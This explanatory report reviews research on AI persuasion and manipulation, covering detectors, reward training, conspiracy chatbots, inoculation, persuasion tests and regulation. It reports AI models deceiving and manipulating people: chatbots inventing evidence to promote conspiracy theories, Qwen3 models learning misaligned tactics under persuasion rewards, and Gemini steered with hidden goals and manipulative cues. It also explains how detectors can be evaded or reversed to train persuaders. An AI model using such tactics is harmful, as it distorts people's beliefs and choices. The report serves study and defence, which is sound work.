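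A detector that looks for the eight cues of Akbulut and colleagues would let through a reply that is full of statistics but contains no guilt, fear or false urgency. That is the right result if the statistics are accurate and relevant, because the reply is then rational persuasion. But if a third of them are wrong, the reader needs a warning and doesn't get one. Automated fact-checking could fill some of this gap. In the 2025 study, a model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and in a test sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But a reply containing only true facts, chosen to hide everything on the other side, would pass both checks.

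### Training a model on the score

Generating a dozen replies for every one sent is wasteful. A manipulator could instead use the score in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for replies that score well and gradually learns to write more like them. The trained model works without the scoring model, so it is easier to copy and use.

Human responses are the expensive part of this process, and researchers have begun to simulate them. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes training a small persuader based on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. A larger Qwen3 model played the listener, and the persuader's reward depended partly on what this simulated listener believed as the conversation went on. The training set had only 1,800 examples. With this method, anyone with modest computing resources can score outcomes without recruiting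 participants. However, the persuader may learn what persuades another language model, which might not persuade people.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) shows that such training can make a model manipulative even if nobody asks for manipulation. The researchers rewarded Qwen3 models of three sizes only for succeeding at persuasion. All three came to use more of the strategies the researchers class as misaligned. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the change carried over to other persuasion tasks, such as showing someone a house or giving nutrition advice. Manipulative tactics evidently earned rewards in training, although cues did not reliably predict success in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments. A company that trains a sales assistant only to sell better could therefore make it manipulative without intending to.

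### The same reversal in chemistry

Drug researchers have shown how easily someone can reverse a protective score. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment with their company's software, which proposed new molecules and used a model that predicted toxicity to avoid dangerous ones. For a conference on the misuse of science, the researchers changed the scoring to reward toxicity. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons, though the team made none of them.

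The comparison holds for outcome predictors, because the toxicity model had also learned from measured effects. It holds less well for cue detectors, since reversing one is more like rewarding molecules for looking dangerous to a chemist. Another difference is that a molecule has to be made before it can harm anyone, which takes skill, equipment and ingredients that governments control, while a message is ready to send as soon as a model has written it. But a persuasive message typically moves its reader by a few points on a scale, and the reader can change their mind again.

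More generally, people who want to avoid detection can use a detector of any kind to test whether their messages escape it.

### Finding audiences and silencing critics

A classifier can also help a campaign decide whom to approach, by estimating from people's public posts what they believe and how firmly. This may be more useful than adapting the message to each person. In the 2025 study, giving a model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one. But the researchers chose participants without regard to how open they were to persuasion. A campaign with these estimates can concentrate on the undecided, or on the few people whom many others follow.

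GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appears to have been building such maps. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University found 399 pages of its internal documents, which became public knowledge in August 2025. The two have since released them as *The GoLaxy Documents*. *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (The New York Times, 2025) reported that the documents show GoLaxy ran campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and collected data on members of the US Congress.

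Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, has analysed the files in more detail. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), its analysis describes a plan to gather at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and sort the people in them into four groups: hardliner, friendly, swing and objective. Each group was to include at least 1,000 key people, whom GoLaxy could then link to campaigns meant to divide Taiwanese society. The company also claimed to have filtered 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users and found about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders. The Taipei Times (2026), reporting on the same analysis, described a database of Taiwanese politicians that recorded their affiliations, jobs, education and religion.

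Some of the files are sales pitches, and Axios could not independently verify the documents (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). Axios counted profiles of at least 117 members of Congress, whereas The Online Citizen described data on all members of the 117th Congress (2021 to 2023), so one of them has probably misread the number. Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control of GoLaxy, although the files list a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological operations among its clients. In *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), Mareike Ohlberg of the German Marshall Fund writes that the fake accounts researchers have traced to the files are at an early stage and do not yet appear to run sophisticated campaigns. The documents are therefore better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell than of what it achieved. None of this reporting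 suggests that the company took its tools from defensive research.

Ohlberg's report also shows how monitoring opinion can turn into suppressing it. In 2016, a central directive made Chinese government bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly to what officials call public opinion incidents. Universities, courts, hospitals and tax offices now routinely buy systems that follow online discussion of their work and flag criticism before it spreads. The same industry often sells tools for acting on the alerts, by censoring the discussion or sending in commentators to redirect it. GoLaxy was advertising a monitoring system as early as 2009. Its example of a crisis to manage was the previous year's Sanlu scandal, which caused justified public anger because contaminated infant formula had made large numbers of babies ill.

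Even a well-meant manipulation detector could be used for manipulation. For example, a post might read, "The water in our district may be unsafe. Come to the town hall tonight, before they vote." The post appeals to fear and urgency, both of which may be reasonable. If a detector flags it as possibly manipulative, officials have a neutral-sounding reason to remove it.

False alarms make this worse. When manipulation is rare, a censor who acts on every flag will remove mostly innocent messages, and may even welcome the extra removals. This harms the people who wrote them, who may never learn why their posts were removed.

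### Using the score to make models manipulate less

Defenders can reverse a score too: a developer who can reward a model for persuading people can also penalise it for using manipulative tactics to do so. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* tested this on the same Qwen3 models by adding a penalty to the persuasion reward whenever a model used misaligned strategies. In the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, the researchers compared a penalty weight of 0.3 with no penalty. The penalty gave a better trade-off between persuasiveness and misaligned tactics when combined with a better starting point, in which the model had fuller guidance in its prompt and had first learned from GPT-5.4-mini's replies. The smaller models showed a similar pattern.

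A developer who wants fewer manipulative tactics, whether or not they work, needs only a cue detector and no data on which messages change people's minds. A manipulator does need such data, so cue detectors are more useful to defenders than to attackers. Outcome predictors also have protective uses. For example, a platform could use one to decide which false messages to answer first, or a developer could use one to check whether a new model persuades people more than the last one. But these uses do not require the predictor to be public.

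A model trained with a penalty from a classifier will tend to learn whatever tactics the classifier overlooks, probably including making many poorly supported claims. A developer would therefore have to reward accuracy too. The 2025 study is somewhat encouraging, because fine-tuning raised the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points without measurably changing how persuasive they were.

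The penalty also protects people only from models whose developers choose to apply it. Someone who trains an open model to run scams will leave it out. But applying it to a chatbot with millions of users could prevent a great deal of manipulation, including manipulation that no one intended.

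## Do countermeasures that persuade people carry the same risk?

Some defences change what people believe, or how they react to a certain kind of message, rather than detecting manipulation. This makes them a form of persuasion too. A chatbot that can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory can presumably talk someone else into one, and a video that teaches people to resist a trick has to show them how it works.

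### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. Participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100, then GPT-4 Turbo rebutted their evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic. The rebuttals reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

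In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. The finding probably holds, since other people have reproduced it. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced it in two independent experiments.

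The original team has since tested which features of the chatbot matter. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed them one at a time in experiments with 2,193 people. In the first experiment, the full version reduced belief by 10.9 points, while a version told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument reduced it by only 3.8. Nothing else the team changed made a detectable difference, including halving the length of the replies and presenting the conversation as a debate, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points.

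In the second experiment, with GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and by 11.8 after a single tailored message, compared with 1.4 in the control group. The single message matters for misuse because a propagandist might struggle to get thousands of people to sit through a conversation, but could easily send each of them one message. The message has to address the person's own reasons for the belief, but many people post those publicly.

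Warning participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds made little difference. Belief still fell by 9.1 points, so a debunking chatbot can probably be open about its purpose and still work, unlike the hidden persuader that the DISARM disclosures exposed.

### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the reverse use on people. Their four experiments included 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100, which left room for belief to move either way. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. Except in the third experiment, the chatbot's instructions for the two conditions differed only in which side to argue, and both allowed it to invent evidence.

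| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |
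| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it was about as effective at promoting the theory as at debunking it. The standard version, with its safeguards in place, tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Publishing a design for a debunking chatbot therefore probably helps a propagandist very little, because the commercial model is already persuasive and anyone can instruct it to promote a theory instead.

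Participants also liked the misleading chatbot better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the debunking chatbot's, and said they learned more from it. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to the misleading chatbot. One likely reason is that they already half believed the theory, so it was agreeing with them.

The effect was reversible. After the conversation, the team told participants that the chatbot might have misled them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the chatbot's false claims one by one. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident at the start that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% confident after talking to the chatbot, and 10% confident after the correction.

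But the conditions for this correction were close to ideal. It came minutes after the deception, the correcting model had the whole transcript, and participants knew that the same researchers were responsible for both. In ordinary life, the operator of a misleading chatbot would not send a correction, and there might be nobody else who had seen the conversation. The experiments also can't show how long an uncorrected false belief would last, since leaving participants misled for two months would be unethical.

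### What happens when the chatbot has to tell the truth

In the third experiment, the team told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, belief rose by about two-thirds less than with the standard version, while its debunking was about as effective as the standard version's. The team had not registered a separate plan for this experiment, but the difference is large.

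Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory, its effect on belief was still 64% of the standard version's.

A chatbot can mislead with true statements, which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call paltering. For example, it could say that NASA probably erased the original tapes of the first Moon landing and leave out that recordings of the broadcast survive. Even without the instruction to be truthful, most of GPT-4o's claims in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate. The most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 points in the second.

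Inventing evidence may not even make a model much more persuasive. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to be conclusive, but Hackenburg and colleagues also found that telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

Unlike the other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually didn't promote the theory when told to and given permission to invent evidence. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14.0 points. So a developer can build a capable model that usually won't promote the theory on request. But this doesn't protect against a propagandist who can choose a different model, and Claude, Gemini and Grok all complied in at least 88% of conversations.

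### Inoculation and whether it works

Prebunking is based on inoculation theory, which calls for a warning that someone may try to manipulate you, a weakened example of the trick, and an explanation of what is wrong with it. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five prebunking videos for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). The videos last about a minute and a half each and cover emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating and personal attacks. Their examples are harmless and funny, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. Because the videos explain tricks rather than facts, they can in principle help with a claim that no one has checked yet.

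In six randomised experiments, 6,464 people watched either one of these videos or a neutral one, then judged ten invented social media posts. In the first five experiments, the videos improved people's ability to recognise the trick by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. The effects on people's judgment of which posts to trust were smaller (0.10 to 0.32), and the effects on which posts they would share were smaller still. The team also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched them, and asked some viewers within a day to name the trick in a headline. These viewers outperformed people who had not seen the advertisement by at most about 4.5 percentage points, just below the smallest effect the team had decided in advance would be of interest.

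Games have produced larger effects. In *Good News about Bad News* (2020), a randomised trial of the *Bad News* game, players improved by 0.60 standard deviations at judging misleading headlines unreliable.

Critics object that such results may only show that players have become more suspicious of everything. Suppose someone rates the reliability of true headlines at 5 out of 7 and false ones at 3, and after playing rates them at 4 and 2. The person is no better at telling the two apart and now trusts real news less, but the change would look like success if only the ratings of false headlines were considered.

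Some evidence supports the critics. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* (2023) measured players of *Bad News* before and after they played. They got better at spotting fake news, but their distrust rose by about the same amount, and their overall ability to tell true news from false did not improve significantly. An early reanalysis of the game experiments reached a similar conclusion.

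Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination, with no general shift towards distrust. Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the critics' reanalysis covered only eight studies. But the dispute continues. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that the game helped people distinguish true from fake Indian headlines.

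Both sides could be right, because the result depends on the test. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022) notes that researchers have mostly tested *Bad News* on posts they wrote themselves, chosen because they used a particular trick. People trained to find that trick will do well on those posts. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (2025), Wang, Phillips and colleagues instead let people scroll through a simulated feed and showed them the video on emotional language partway through. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when every post in the feed was artificial and written to test that trick. With real tweets, or with other tricks mixed in, the effect disappeared. Some of the real tweets were probably emotional but not manipulative, so sharing them was no failure, but that doesn't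 explain the result for the mixed feed, where all the posts were artificial.

### Does teaching the tactics help manipulators?

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested how their own material works when an attacker uses it. They had analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages to find which persuasion strategies misinformation uses and which tend to appear together. They turned the findings into a briefing, adding a reminder that a persuasive style does not prove a claim false. Among 749 Americans, the briefing did not significantly improve average judgement. It did widen the gap between ratings of true and false claims on unfamiliar topics, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, and it did not reduce belief in true claims.

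For the attacker test, the team had a language model write 2,000 false claims, some with guidance from the playbook, and had another model rate their believability while playing 100 different people. The guidance raised the average rating from 2.68 to 2.94 out of 7, still below the 3.13 scored by false claims already in circulation about the same events. When the simulated readers received the briefing first, they rated the most believable set lower than they had rated the unguided claims without the briefing.

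So the defence outweighed the attack, but only for readers who had been briefed. An attacker can use the playbook against everyone, including the many people who will never be briefed. The simulation probably also exaggerates the benefit, because the briefing widened the gap between true and false claims by 1.29 points for a language model but by only 0.23 for people. Guo and colleagues share their labelled claims and generation prompts only on request, which is a sensible precaution because nobody has measured how much an attacker would gain with real readers.

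Short videos about familiar tricks are a much smaller concern. Of the chatbots Costello and colleagues tested, the weakest was the one denied facts, which relied more on stories and appeals to empathy. But someone who has learned to notice emotional language is no better prepared for false statistics.

Inoculation could do more harm if someone used it against the truth. Older inoculation research built resistance to particular arguments, and the method doesn't require those arguments to be wrong. A company that expects an accurate report about its dangerous product could warn customers that activists will try to frighten them, then show them a weak version of the complaint and rebut it. None of the trials described here tested this.

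### Does truth favour the defender?

There is a reasonable argument that persuasion favors true claims. People are less gullible than many assume, and strong arguments move them more than weak ones. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. If language models let everyone produce plenty of arguments with almost no effort, the side with better evidence should win. The objection is that a listener can't check evidence in the middle of a conversation, so invented facts may work as well as real ones, which would give liars more to choose from.

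The average changes in belief in the experiments support the objection. Models that were free to lie moved people towards conspiracy theories about as far as they moved people away from them, even though a fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false. But large shifts were more common with debunking. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7% that far.

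Debunking also had a clear advantage over promotion in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion raised the share who would post in favour by no more than 8.8 points with any model. Perhaps people are more careful when their reputation is at stake. If real posting follows the same pattern, a campaign that relies on its targets to spread a rumour will get less help from them than the changes in belief suggest, but this would not hinder a swindler who needs only one person to believe something privately.

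Defenders also lose much less influence by being honest. The instruction to use only true claims removed most of the promoting chatbot's effect but barely reduced the debunking chatbot's. Accuracy does tend to fall as developers make models more persuasive, but false claims do not seem to be necessary, at least on this kind of topic. A health agency, or an army answering hostile propaganda, could probably give up lying without losing much influence.

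All this assumes that good evidence exists. Models have been trained on decades of detailed rebuttals of popular conspiracy theories, but a rumour about an explosion this morning has no rebuttals yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb et al., 2026) begins to study that harder case. The defender also has to get people to listen. These participants had signed up for a survey. Outside a survey, a committed believer may never open a debunking chatbot, but a misleading chatbot can reach the same person by posing as a helpful assistant.

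## What do tests of AI persuasiveness measure, and what else do they produce?

In most tests of AI persuasiveness, as in the conspiracy experiments, people rate a belief before and after a conversation, and the study includes a control group. These tests measure the chatbot's efficacy, meaning how much it changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with the control group.

Researchers need the control group because ratings can change without any persuasion. Suppose people who talk to a persuasive chatbot go from 40 to 52 out of 100, while the control group goes from 40 to 43. Three of the 12 points would probably have come anyway, perhaps because answering the question twice made people think about it, so the estimated effect is 9 points. Random assignment ensures that, apart from the chatbot, the groups differ only by chance. Researchers usually also adjust for each person's first rating,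 which makes the estimate more precise.

The meaning of the result depends on what the control group does. If they chat with an AI about a neutral topic, the experiment measures the total effect of the persuasive conversation. If they read written arguments for the same side, it measures only how much more persuasive the chatbot is than those arguments, which may be very little even for a persuasive chatbot.

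Some tests also measure propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Measuring propensity requires transcripts and a cue detector, but no data on what anyone came to believe.

### Tests on simulated people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some laboratories have a language model play the listener. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a test in which ten models tried to reverse a simulated voter's attitude. Success rates ranged from 82.2% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 to 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

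The laboratory counted any movement in the intended direction as a success, however small, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the 10 or 15 points typical of experiments on people, which are average effects. A persuader who moved each of 100 listeners by 1 point would have a success rate of 100% and an average effect of 1 point, while one who moved 50 of them by 30 points and the rest not at all would have a success rate of 50% and an average effect of 15 points. Converting one measure into the other requires data on how far each person moved.

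The choice of listener is an even bigger problem. Developers train language models to please their users, and Liu and colleagues believe this makes them easy to persuade. They therefore trained two Qwen 2.5 models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of how people behaved when someone tried to persuade them. The average shift produced by the same eight persuaders then fell by 62% in the smaller model and 49% in the larger one, so the original scores had partly measured how compliant the listener was.

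Even the ranking of models depended on the task. In another test, the models tried to manipulate a simulated voter's choice. Doubao had the lowest success rate at reversing attitudes but the highest at changing votes, at 94.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from joint first to seventh.

Simulated listeners are still useful for trying things that would be wrong to try on people. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated artificial conversations alongside their experiments, and could give the model more aggressive instructions because no real person would see its replies. When told to manipulate, the model used a manipulative cue in 64.5% of its replies to simulated people, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real ones. The researchers think this difference is mainly because simulated participants behave differently in conversation, though the more aggressive instructions may have contributed.

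### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

The human part of the DeepMind study had nine experiments, covering three topics in each of three countries. It included 3,590 participants in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. About a third of them turned over cards arguing for one side, and the rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro. The model had a hidden goal and was either instructed to use manipulative cues (explicit steering) or given no such instruction (non-explicit steering).

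On public policy, participants said whether they supported a proposal, then whether they would sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign. On investments, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a bonus on their strategy. On health, they chose between two supplements, one stronger but with worse side effects, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers explained afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

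The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. The rows on switching cover only people who initially disagreed with the side the cards or the model promoted.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
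| Policy: agreed to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investments: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: gave up money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The paper reports odds ratios, which can make the effects sound larger than they are. The odds of switching are the number of people who switched divided by the number who didn't. On public policy, the odds were 0.46 with the cards and 0.96 with the manipulative model, an odds ratio of 2.1. But the share of people who switched was 31% with the cards and 49% with the model, well short of double.

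The model had by far its largest effect on investments. On policy, it changed opinions and got more people to sign the petition, but the difference in donations could have been due to chance. On health, the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards, and it was worse at strengthening a preference people already had.

The health result is probably due partly to better cards. They looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, and they changed more minds than the cards on policy or investments. The model may also have been worse on health. Participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable there, and the researchers suspect that its built-in caution on medical topics made it stick closely to its instructions. A company that tested only health advice might conclude that its model was barely persuasive, even though a test on investments would show the opposite.

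The manipulative instructions made the clearest difference on health, where 55% of people switched supplements, compared with 41% when the model had only the hidden goal. On investments, the share of people whose existing preference became much stronger rose from 42% to 49% with the instructions. On policy, the instructions made no reliable difference to any outcome.

Akbulut and colleagues therefore warn against using propensity to predict efficacy. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning outsiders and raising doubts about other sources of information were correlated with more change in belief. The model may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires. The team also tested many such correlations without adjusting for the number of tests,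 so some may be due to chance.

The count of manipulative cues is also uncertain. The language model that counted them was 95% accurate on clear examples labelled by outside experts, but it matched people's judgments only 57% of the time on a set of mostly borderline cases. Explicit instructions probably made the tested model much more manipulative, but the exact rate of 30.3% depends on how the judge model treats borderline replies.

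Results also varied by country, and India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to sign up for something or give money, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. Measuring only beliefs would not have shown this greater willingness to act.

Few participants seem to have realised how one-sided the chatbot was. On policy topics, they rated it an average of 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective when it had a hidden goal, and 3.5 when it also used manipulative cues.

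### AI against debaters and canvassers

A shift of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders across four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. They told the models to persuade by providing information, not to manipulate, so the study measures persuasion in general.

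In three of the experiments, participants rated one of ten positions on British policy, then exchanged text messages with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes without being told which. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

To motivate the human persuaders, the researchers offered most groups a top prize of £1,000. To find naturally persuasive people, they ran a three-week tournament with 1,154 crowd workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

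| Persuader | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Best crowd workers from the tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

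For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they used about 50% more checkable claims, but their 1-point improvement could have been chance.

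Limiting the AI to human speed and message length closed the gap with the coached debaters. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. With the limit, the AI's lead was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Being able to write so much is a great advantage in a text chat, but perhaps a much smaller one in a spoken argument.

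The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £824,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI told people what a donation would achieve in practice. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain.

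The canvassers had to type and could not paste in prepared text, though they probably did most of their usual work by talking. The stakes were also tiny. The researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and detected no effect of the earlier conversation with either the AI or the canvassers.

Elections are a more consequential setting. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the chatbots persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence, the same approach that worked best on policy questions.

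All of these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and many were paid to read long messages from a stranger. The results don't show whether a real campaign could get the same attention.

### What a test leaves behind

A credible test of AI manipulation has to try hard to make the model manipulative. If the model just refuses a request to manipulate someone, the company learns little about what a determined criminal could do with it. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its study, King (2026) says the team simulated misuse by explicitly prompting the model to manipulate people. The better researchers do this, the more useful their materials might be to someone who wants to manipulate people for real.

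The steering prompts are the simplest by-product. They would be of little use on policy, but they are more worrying on health, where the instructions increased switching by 14 percentage points. However, the health choice was between two invented supplements, and the model had been unusually weak without the instructions. The same prompt might add much less to a model that was already persuasive on health.

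Transcripts of successful persuasion are probably more valuable, especially when they include each person's belief before and after the conversation, as the data behind the 2025 reward model did. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and measurements calculated from the rest, such as the number of claims. They withheld the other transcripts under a UK AI Security Institute policy, because transcripts often contain personal data and because someone could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects to train a persuasion model.

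DeepMind has been more open. King says the company is releasing all the materials needed to run the same kind of study, and the team writes in the paper that it aims to release its data too. Other laboratories can use the materials to repeat the test on a different model or in another country, which is valuable because results vary so much between topics and places. A manipulator could also use them to compare prompts, but would still have to recruit participants.

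Tests can also produce software, such as the debaters' coaching tool, which shows people where their arguments failed and what a stronger persuader would have written. A political campaign might buy such a tool, but it has little reason to so far, because the debaters barely improved. A campaign would do better to follow the study's general finding by having a fast model supply plenty of information, and the 2025 study had already published most of that finding.

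Whether a test produces a trained persuader depends on its method. Akbulut and colleagues, and Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026, only prompted existing models. Prompting doesn't produce a trained persuader, but it may underestimate what a persistent adversary could achieve by training a model on results. Some defensive training could also be adapted to produce a persuader. Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for keeping its opinion while another model argued with it. If the arguing model were trained instead, and rewarded for changing the listener's mind, much the same set-up would produce a persuader, though perhaps one that works only on other language models.

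Ethical limits keep these tests milder than real manipulation. DeepMind's researchers could not try to do participants real harm, so they used small sums and fictitious products. King says the company is exploring how to test more serious situations ethically, including conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video and AI agents. Tests of more serious situations would be more informative about the worst cases, but they would also produce transcripts showing how to persuade people on the subjects they care about most.

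### Who asks for these tests

The European Union has the broadest requirement. Its AI Act already bans systems that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm by using subliminal techniques or exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The Act also requires companies to assess and reduce large-scale risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet this requirement. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter describe it as voluntary in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and companies may show that they comply in other ways.

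According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They have to estimate how likely and how serious each risk is, and reduce it if it is unacceptable. Assessing manipulation could involve an experiment on people, but the duty to assess a risk is broader than a duty to run any particular test.

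The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This covers persuasion as well as deception, so a model could pose the risk even if everything it generated were true. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) considers the definition too abstract and wants the Commission to name concrete threats, such as personalised messages that discourage people from voting. A test of that threat would measure turnout among the targeted voters. DeepMind's supplement choices and Hackenburg's policy ratings can't substitute for that measurement.

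artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement, a year after the rules took effect. Companies and officials are still working out what a good assessment looks like. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that signed the code has discussed how to identify realistic manipulation scenarios.

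Google DeepMind set its own threshold in September 2025. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The current threshold, in the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be likely to lead to additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

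DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against this threshold before its first public release. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must write a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must agree before the company releases the model. That decision can take into account whether competitors already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. A model could therefore be dangerous compared with a world without AI but add little to the risk that already exists.

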